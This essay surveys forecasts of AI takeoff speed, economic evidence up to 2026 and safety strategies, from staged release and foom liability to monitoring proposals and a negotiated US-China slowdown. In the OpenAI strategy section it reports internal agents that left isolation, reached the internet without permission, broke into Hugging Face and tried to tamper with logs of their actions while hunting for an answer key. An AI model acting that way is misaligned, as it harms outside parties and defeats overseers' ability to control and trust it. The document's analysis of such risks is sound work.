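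If AI still can't do some tasks, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model development where it can easily check its own work, and then progress stalls. If two steps of training each use half the computing power and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. The next spurt can't start until AI can improve the other step. An early acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

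### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Several measures of AI's contribution have risen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the following figures, and Chan and colleagues report the one on autonomous work:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| METR study of experienced programmers, early 2025 | AI slowed them down |
| METR survey of technical workers, published May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive, by their own estimates |
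| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | about 4 times, by their own estimates |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times as many lines |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal AI coding, over six months to July 2026 | up 100-fold |

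These figures don't measure how much faster AI improves. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be writing longer programs or skipping work that used to seem necessary. If the 26% is a share of staff time and AI now does that work without taking up any of their time, staff can get through about 1.35 times as much work as before (1/0.74), plus whatever they gain from AI's help with the rest. Experiments may still take as long as before. OpenAI's figure shows that the company finds AI coding worth a lot of computing power, but the share may have started very low.

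AI has begun to contribute to judgement as well as coding. In one Anthropic comparison of choices about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues use such evidence to check whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates without extra inputs if the product exceeds 1:

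software gained per unit of research effort × research effort gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained per unit of software.

They set the first quantity to 1, since software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and set the third to 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

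Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). Meeting the threshold of 15% a point would have required research to become more than nine times as productive. The team thinks even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from engineers' own estimates.

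This is good evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining on average over that period, but the average could hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent return would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

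### A leap in capability with ordinary growth

Faster AI research can eventually make the whole economy grow explosively. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which progress in one research sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. The strengths of these feedback loops add together. In a simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues derive, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would together pass the threshold of 1 for explosive growth, although neither would alone. In the NBER paper's simulation, which uses recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

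Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But the economic loops include slower steps than the software loop does. A company has to sell its AI, its customers have to reorganise their work, and someone has to build the chips and data centres that the extra income pays for. The software loop could run for months before much of this happens.

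AI might also become far better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The software loop can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. AI can often test a change to a program within minutes and learn from the result, so software, mathematics and similar fields could advance quickly, while work with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as running a hospital, might hardly change. This gap may not last, because a narrow system could discover how to make AI learn from much less data, which would quickly benefit other fields.

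Existing output statistics would be a poor guide to whether AI research was accelerating ahead of the rest of the economy. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Even if an AI company with $100 billion in yearly sales tripled them in a year, the extra $200 billion would be less than 0.2% of world output.

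A company that expected its lead to grow might also choose to sell less. Computers running AI researchers can't serve customers, a tradeoff that Hanson accused Shulman of overlooking in 2008. If each month of research brings only modest gains, the company does better to sell. If it expects λ/β to stay well above 1, using more of its computers for research could give it a much larger lead later, though its investors would have to accept lower income in the meantime. Much of the activity visible to outsiders in economic data would then be spending on chips, power stations and data centres, which would be hard to tell apart from the investment boom already under way.

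## How the early predictions compare with events up to 2026

Most early forecasts with dates or growth rates were too fast. Good guessed that a machine able to design a better one would arrive in 1978, and Yudkowsky's 1999 plan set a target of 2010 for superhuman AI. In 2011 the Singularity Institute still had no AI product. Yudkowsky had chosen 2010 because he wanted AI to arrive before self-replicating nanotechnology, which hasn't arrived either. He did choose the first market well. He expected AI to prove itself in programming, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he could still be right.

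Kurzweil's growth figures were less accurate. Under Kling's version of the rule, American productivity would have grown 14% a year in the decade to 2025, multiplying output per worker by 3.7. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), puts growth in output per hour at 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, a rate that would multiply it by about 1.26 in a decade. The average since 1947 is 2.2% a year.

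Hanson's forecast of a tenfold jump in growth depends on machines that can do nearly every job, so ordinary growth without them isn't evidence against it.

### One project or many

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" that would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In Yudkowsky's summary, Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the economy around them to "undergo a collective FOOM of self-improvement".

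So far AI has developed much more as Hanson expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models of similar ability. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and trail by some months. The leading developers are also large companies with enormous computing budgets, which is strong evidence against the institute's old hope that a small team could build advanced AI first.

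This is weaker evidence against foom itself. Yudkowsky expected the jump to come once an AI could redesign itself, and AI may not have reached that point. Public models also understate the leaders' advantage because the companies keep stronger models in-house, so a rival three months behind the public models could be further behind the internal ones. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November.

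### A published scorecard

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum post from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, is the most careful attempt to grade the 2008 debate. To avoid cherry-picking, it draws only on the collected debate and its follow-ups, and looks for predictions on which there was strong evidence by then. It gives each point to the man whose readers would have been less surprised by events.

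| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, promising? | It had "a truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" | Apart from a little mathematics, it was "bogus" | Yudkowsky |
| Would brain emulations or AI come first? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AIs easily share what they learn? | Yes, as designs converge | No, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language" | Hanson |
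| Would one project's improvements help others? | Yes | No, if designs stayed incompatible | Hanson |
| What would drive progress? | "vast mental content and computational resources" | Mainly better algorithms | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Yes, a great deal of it | Much less, with the right architecture | Too unclear to call |

The author concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, and that his habit of relying on economic ideas with a record of successful prediction had helped him. Readers disputed several points.

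Some of them would have said Yudkowsky was right about sharing. Developers usually train each new language model from scratch, and averaging two models' weights works only if the models shared a starting point and their early training. Others replied that hobbyists were already training small models on GPT-4's output, and that researchers had joined image models to language models at little cost. Both sides describe the technology correctly. But the debate was about whether a leader's discoveries would spread to its rivals, and rivals can learn from published methods and from a model's answers without copying any part of the model itself. Open-weight models lag the leading models by only a short time, which suggests that a lot of knowledge does spread.

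The case for the importance of computing power is more secure. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". By the author's figures, better algorithms made training 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. One reader objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Another pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop, so thinking may need little computing power even if finding the right program needs a lot. The author answered that laptop-sized models were much less capable and couldn't keep learning. Yudkowsky's guess was about what is possible, so nobody has refuted it, but anyone who planned around it would have badly misjudged who could build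 advanced AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over content and architecture involved two questions, and each man was right about one. A general learning method made Cyc's hand-entered facts unnecessary, as Yudkowsky expected. One reader thought this deserved far more weight, because Hanson admired Cyc out of a belief that intelligence would take a lot of custom engineering for each skill. But language models became capable by learning from a large share of everything people have written, which is the inherited content Hanson said an AI would need.

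Yudkowsky's best counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Hanson thought it was weak evidence, since his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without inherited human knowledge. In 2023 a reader could still side with Hanson because AI systems mostly imitated experts and produced little new knowledge. That argument no longer holds, because AI produced new mathematics in 2026. AI seems to have needed human knowledge to get started, but this hasn't limited it to what people already knew.

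Emulations look about as distant as they did in 2008, so AI has clearly come first. Hanson thought emulations were only slightly more likely to arrive first, so his forecast was a small mistake. The mistake matters more for his safety arguments, because an emulation starts with a human's values and a trained AI may not.

One reader preferred to postpone most of the scoring until closer to the intelligence explosion, but thought Yudkowsky was already clearly ahead on short timelines and very general AI systems, and Hanson on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell to the world. That is a fairer summary than the author's verdict of a narrow win for Hanson, and it has held up since. Waiting makes sense for predictions about the intelligence explosion itself, but not for those about the years before it, which the Singularity Institute had based its plans on.

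### Extraordinary mathematics and ordinary growth

By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in six months of 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. Economic growth over the same period was unremarkable:

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World growth, 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 3.5% in 2025 |
| US growth, 2026 (forecast) | 2.3% | 3.1% average since 1947 |
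| US growth, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| US output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 2.2% average since 1947 |
| Workers' share of US business output | 52.7% | lowest since records began in 1947 |

The forecasts are from the International Monetary Fund, as reported in Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The third-quarter figure is from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and the last two rows are from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

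Quarterly growth figures vary widely, so the 4.3% may not be the start of a lasting acceleration. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% two quarters later. The bureau's first estimate for the latest quarter was lower, at 3.4%.

AI contributes to growth mostly because companies are spending so much on it. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI it houses proves useful. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) adds that much of the American spending went on imported equipment, which reduced the net contribution. Even in the IMF's optimistic scenario, where AI investment pays off well, world output in 2029 is only 0.6% higher than in its main forecast, according to the China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026).

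Productivity growth is a slightly stronger hint of an effect from AI. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. But that only returns growth to its long-run average, and the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT's release. Over the past year, output per hour rose 5.0% at non-financial corporations and fell slightly in manufacturing. This pattern is consistent with AI raising productivity, since the effect would probably appear in offices before factories. However, BLS doesn't attribute these changes to any cause, and one year of strong growth is weak evidence.

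The labour market data are equally hard to interpret. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old, and few firms could have used it to replace staff. Higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could have started the decline, even if AI is now prolonging it. These figures don't yet show the lasting technological unemployment that Vinge listed among the signs of an approaching singularity.

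### Why a proof barely registers in output

In October OpenAI released papers on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. The model had fully solved 63% of those 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Even at $1,000 per attempt, all 4,000 attempts would have cost $4 million, about what the world economy produces in a second.

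Statisticians value most output at what buyers pay for it, so a proof that sells for little adds little to measured output, however hard it was to find. It can raise output later if someone uses it to make something people want. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. He had no doubt, though, that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would eventually find valuable uses for some of them.

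AI's success in mathematics shows that it can outperform the best people at very demanding intellectual work. But proofs are unusually easy to check, so this doesn't show that AI can do work that is harder to check, such as organising a construction site.

### Three explanations that fit the same figures

Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, so his view predicts very capable AI alongside ordinary growth. People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy predict the same thing. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, and general-purpose AI has been on sale for only about four years.

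The figures also fit the beginning of Christiano's gradual acceleration. His simple sum has AI output tripling every year while human output stays fixed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. A year at that rate comes to $40 billion, or about 0.02% of world output. If we put OpenAI's sales into the sum and let them keep tripling, this is how much they add to world growth:

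| Year from now | Added to world growth |
|---|---|
| First | 0.04 percentage points |
| Second | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 1.2 |
| Fifth | 3.5 |
| Sixth | 10 |

For the first three years, the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the world economy. The table isn't a forecast. Counting other companies' sales would bring the dates forward, while subtracting OpenAI's payments to its suppliers would push them back. The tripling of revenue may also be ending. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

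So ordinary growth in 2026 barely favours any of the three views over the others. Revenue is slightly more informative. By Christiano's calculation, revenue reaching $50 billion without a fast takeoff multiplies the odds of a slow takeoff by about 2.6, but only for people who think today's systems are on the path to a takeoff.

### Observations that would separate them

| What to watch | Abrupt local takeoff | Slow diffusion | Gradual acceleration |
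|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | no clear prediction | levels off while still a small share of world output | keeps multiplying until it is several per cent of world output |
| World growth | ordinary until the break | close to today's rate for decades | passes 5% and then 10% within a few years |
| The leader's advantage | grows from months to what would once have been years of progress | stays modest | stays modest, because rivals keep up |
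| Factories, robots and power stations | change little before the break | change slowly | expand rapidly before AI becomes overwhelming |

Revenue is the earliest of these signs that outsiders can follow. If the industry's total sales tripled each year for another three years, the view that AI will spread slowly through the economy would become hard to defend. If sales stalled while AI kept getting more capable, gradual acceleration would look less likely, unless a shortage of chips or a price war explained the stall. A year of 10% world growth clearly caused by AI would favour Christiano, as Yudkowsky has agreed. Going by the figures above, though, such a year might not come until the early 2030s even if Christiano is right.

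Slow diffusion and an abrupt takeoff are much harder to tell apart, because they predict nearly the same output statistics until the takeoff begins. AI companies hold most of the evidence that could distinguish them, including how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell and whether AI research keeps speeding up even when growth in computing power does not.

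## Safety strategies since 2023 for gradual and for abrupt change

Governments and AI companies have to choose safety measures before they can tell from revenue or growth figures whether takeoff will be gradual or abrupt. Since 2023 they have had several detailed proposals to choose from, each based on an expectation about how fast AI will improve and spread. Some of these proposals would do harm if that expectation were wrong.

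### Releasing systems step by step

In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for gradual release. OpenAI expected powerful AI to greatly speed up progress worldwide, and thought people would adjust better to a series of changes than to one sudden one. It planned to release increasingly powerful systems, see what went wrong, and fix the problems while the stakes were low, hoping to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release would also give governments time to regulate and the economy time to adapt.

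This is nearly the opposite of the early Friendly AI strategy, in which a small team had to solve the problem before launching anything. It works only if developers can learn about strong systems from the failures of weak ones, and if the releases don't speed up competition so much that nobody has time to apply those lessons. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it change its plans. It also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the early ones were slow, and thought that leading developers might then need to slow down together.

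OpenAI later leaned further towards gradual change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, it came to see AGI as the result of steady improvements and wanted to learn about safety from today's systems instead of planning for theoretical ones. The article notes that this also suits the company's commercial strategy.

In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents were working on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents were looking for an answer key, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

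The incident supports the hope that smaller failures will come before catastrophic ones. But it happened during internal testing, so customers couldn't have discovered the problem first, however gradually OpenAI released its products.

OpenAI responded to the warning with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

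OpenAI now asks for more than gradual release. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, expects AI to drive more and more of its own development over the next few years. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants common safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce, and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until those standards exist. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, calls for mandatory American rules for the few most capable laboratories. He writes that the company will slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough.

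But Pachocki also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improving AI, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A company that slows down alone loses some of its lead, so it has a reason to resume before it is ready. OpenAI's current position therefore depends much more on rivals and governments than its 2023 plan did.

### Resilience and liability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their safety strategy on slow adoption of AI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control. More jobs would consist of supervising AI, and firms would find that a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using.

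Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and relying on a few developers makes the world more fragile if one of them fails. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a model writing an email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put more effort into the filters that protect the recipient. They also want incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research on which risks are real. OpenAI has adopted part of this language in *Built for broad benefit*, which compares resilience to the seat belts and other systems that made cars broadly beneficial.

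If AI capability jumps while the economy still looks normal, these defences may not be enough. Chan and colleagues explain why the danger varies by field. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time. Resilience also works only if society survives to recover. Better filters and medical defences would still be useful in an abrupt takeoff, so the serious mistake would be to reject limits on the most capable systems because diffusion had been slow so far.

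In the Hugging Face incident, the agents took access that nobody had granted, which is some evidence against the view that AI has only as much power as people give it. But ordinary security work can make this kind of failure less likely.

Robin Hanson, who still thought a sudden local takeoff unlikely, proposed "foom liability" in 2023 as a cheap precaution against being wrong. An AI's owner would pay for certain kinds of harm even without having been careless, and would pay far more if the harm resembled the start of a foom:

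damages = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight features contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deliberately deceived people.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.
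- Its owner had monitored it negligently.

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2, and an AI causes $9 million of harm. With none of these features, the owner would pay $10 million. In a case like Hugging Face, a court might count four: agency, a wide range of tasks, deception and theft. The owner would then pay $160 million. Hanson also wanted developers to carry insurance so that they could afford such awards. With their own money at stake, insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge more for risky projects.

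The proposal assumes that smaller incidents will come before a catastrophe and leave someone able to sue. If the first serious incident kills everyone, no damages can be collected. Even in a smaller disaster, a developer can't pay more than it and its insurer own, so damages above that amount add no deterrence. Agency and a wide range of tasks were warning signs in 2023, but they now describe ordinary commercial products. With F at 2, those two features alone would quadruple the damages for many routine accidents, so the list of warning signs would need revising to single out the dangerous cases.

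### How gradual change could leave people powerless

Slow change might be unsafe even if each accident is manageable. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without any AI rebelling or any one actor seizing power.

Firms and states serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so people have influence beyond their votes and purchases. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human labour, each firm or state has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines loses much less by neglecting its citizens. The new wealth can also fund lobbying and persuasion, which weaken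 the laws that still protect people.

*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a podcast interview, describes the same competitive pressure. Companies run entirely by AIs drive out those that wait for human decisions, and countries that hold back face rivals whose economies become ten and then a hundred times as large as theirs. Such gaps can open even if the cautious country keeps growing. If it grows 10% a year and a rival that starts at the same size grows 30%, the rival's economy is ten times as large after 14 years.

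Oil-rich states provide a limited precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue often tax their citizens lightly and are less accountable to them. Norway has avoided this, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If the comparison holds, people need to secure their political influence before the state gets most of its revenue from AI.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions and strengthening democratic control. They also call for research on how a whole society of AIs, firms and governments can stay aligned with people. Labour's share of income is one possible measure of people's influence. Workers' share of US business output reached a record low in 2026, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

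One reply is that people can lose their jobs and still own most of the wealth. Hanson recommended in 1994 that workers move their savings into diversified assets, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest a wealth tax and a universal basic income if AI causes mass unemployment. Either could keep people comfortable, but only if governments continue to enforce property rights or pay benefits. Kokotajlo worries in his 80,000 Hours interview that governments will care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

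A better reply is that aligned AI could help people defend their interests. A voter's AI adviser could explain which policies would weaken voters and help them organise against those policies. This would remove much of the ignorance that lets people gradually lose power. It wouldn't by itself remove competitive pressure, because a country that understands the danger of replacing its officials with AI could still fear a rival that has already done so. The advisers would also have to serve their users rather than the companies that built them.

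If people remain necessary as supervisors, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they would not lose their bargaining power in the first place. Other people might keep some bargaining power through jobs in which customers prefer a human. Shulman doubts that many such preferences would last, giving the example of a robot nanny that is always available, never loses patience and has learned from caring for millions of children.

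If takeoff is abrupt, measuring human influence gives little protection, because an AI could take power while most people still have jobs. But the argument about disempowerment still applies if developers solve alignment during an abrupt takeoff, because an AI can serve its owner faithfully while making everyone else unnecessary.

### Questions to settle before an intelligence explosion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI systems doing research to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It illustrates this pace by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations,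 later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

The paper acknowledges that AI advisers could help politicians make better decisions faster. But people would still have to understand the advice, and legislatures would still meet on their usual schedules. If technology advanced faster, politicians would therefore get less done between one development and the next, much as if they had slowed down.

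The paper rejects the view that everything depends on alignment. Many people expect that if developers get alignment right, superintelligence will solve the other problems. Some problems will arise before superintelligence is available, however, and some opportunities will close before then. Countries may agree to share power while each of them could still lose the race, for example, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards. The paper lists six kinds of early work:

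- Spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keep the best AI available to many parties.
- Make it more likely that the politicians and executives in charge are competent and accountable.
- Build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice, and get people used to them.
- Remove rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI.
- Begin designing institutions for new problems, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space.
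- Help people understand what an intelligence explosion would involve, so that they lose less time when it starts.

Most of this programme would do little harm if AI progress turned out to be slow. Better forecasting and more accountable leaders would be useful anyway. Laws about digital beings or property in space are riskier, because legislators acting decades early may set bad precedents. The programme would be inadequate if takeoff lasted only weeks, since the leading project's alignment methods and security would then matter far more than most institutions. Its first recommendation also has a drawback in any abrupt takeoff, because wider access to the best AI gives more people a chance to misuse it.

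### Watching and pacing automated research

Chan and colleagues focus on the research that could start an intelligence explosion. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think this could cause an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence preliminary. They want governments to prepare measures now and put them into effect as evidence arrives.

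Their first priority is visibility into AI companies. Companies would report to governments and auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. They would also report incidents involving internal AI systems. Governments could place independent inspectors inside some companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

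Sarma and colleagues at RAND also consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden gain in capability. They add that no company wants to be the only one reporting figures on this automation, because competitors and regulators could use them against it. An industry-wide agreement or a legal requirement would reduce this problem. Reports would also have to be frequent, because if progress became ten times as fast as it is today, a quarterly report would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

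The second group of proposals would slow or redirect the research if necessary. Governments could require safety measures before a company continues its research, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could isolate dangerous tests from the internet and work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs. They could develop tools to check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except the one it favours.

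The third group would help society adapt. It includes emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, better medical defences, and AI tools that help citizens detect unlawful uses of AI by the state.

If an explosion never comes, the reporting will have taken companies some time and given researchers useful data. Limits on research would do more harm, because they delay medicines and other benefits. Keeping those limits in reserve reduces the harm from a false alarm, but someone then has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to impose them. The share of code that AI writes would be a bad trigger, since it can pass 80% without an explosion. A rule that requires proof of acceleration may take effect too late.

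### Plan A and a negotiated slowdown

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he doesn't think developers will have solved alignment by then. His group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a response called Plan A in its scenario *AI 2040* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

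Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, and Kokotajlo's interview explain the main steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips, about 98.5% of them by the group's estimate, and move them to data centres that inspectors from both sides can audit.
3. They ban rapid intelligence explosions and make companies publish their AI research. A shared ceiling on capabilities rises at the same pace for both countries, so other developers can catch up.
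4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment.
5. They go further only when they are confident that the next systems will be safe. The pause can last well beyond 2040 if necessary.

Each country can inspect the other, so neither has to rely on trust. The first verification equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The group thinks China might agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. If the deal collapsed, either side could destroy data centres built since the deal began, so that the race would not resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

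Plan A slows AI research, but economic growth is still far above normal. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The countries cap growth at one doubling a year, partly for military reasons. Alexander calculates that if America grew 150% a year and China 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years.

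The plan's social policy also depends on this growth. Every citizen receives a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after an adjustment for rapidly falling prices. For about 340 million Americans, the 2035 dividend would total about $540 trillion. That is more than four times world output in 2025 at market exchange rates, or three times after adjusting for price differences between countries. If weak links kept growth near today's rate, the government couldn't pay close to that much, though it could still tax AI companies to support people who lost their jobs.

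The group gives three reasons not to delay for much longer than a decade. Arms control treaties tend to break down. China or America could hide the remaining 1.5% of chips, and the group estimates that a secret project might reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The plan's main gamble is therefore that human researchers and expert-level AIs can solve alignment before the agreement fails.

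Kokotajlo and his coauthors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. These estimates are judgments, but they show that he recommends the plan only because he considers the alternatives worse.

If AI progress stalls on its own, the countries will have reorganised a major industry and inspected each other's data centres to prevent something that was not imminent. The ceiling would cost little if no AI reached it, but moving chips and publishing trade secrets would be expensive from the start. Alexander accepts that he is "wrong about everything" if AI will bring only a few useful innovations in the 2040s. If superintelligence needs much less hardware than the group expects, the plan fails because inspectors would be watching the wrong computers.

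Plan A requires leaders to believe by about 2028 that they are in a race to superintelligence with China. A reader of the announcement objected that a government that believed this might simply take over the AI companies. It could then slow research if it wanted to, but the takeover would also concentrate power in the way Plan A tries to prevent.

Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to join, since Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances. One of his smaller proposals would make AI companies use 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. This would slow AI's use in improving AI and speed up the spread of existing systems. The economy would then change while AI was less capable, which would make an abrupt takeoff more like the gradual one Christiano described.

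### Measures that suit both expectations, and measures that conflict

The strategies give different answers to the four questions that depend on the pace of takeoff:

| Strategy | Warning | Correction | Concentration of power | Timing of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | problems with released systems | after each release | give many people access | alongside new products |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | accidents over decades | adapt and recover | keep many developers | as risks become clear |
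| Hanson | lawsuits over smaller incidents | developers and insurers act between incidents | not a main aim | before each risky use |
| Kulveit and colleagues | declining human influence | harder as people lose leverage | keep institutions dependent on people | before AI replaces most workers |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | too little once it begins | too slow by trial and error | agree to share power early | now, for whatever can't wait |
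| Chan and colleagues | reports from inside AI companies | conditions and pauses prepared in advance | audits and limits on state use of AI | prepare now, act on evidence |
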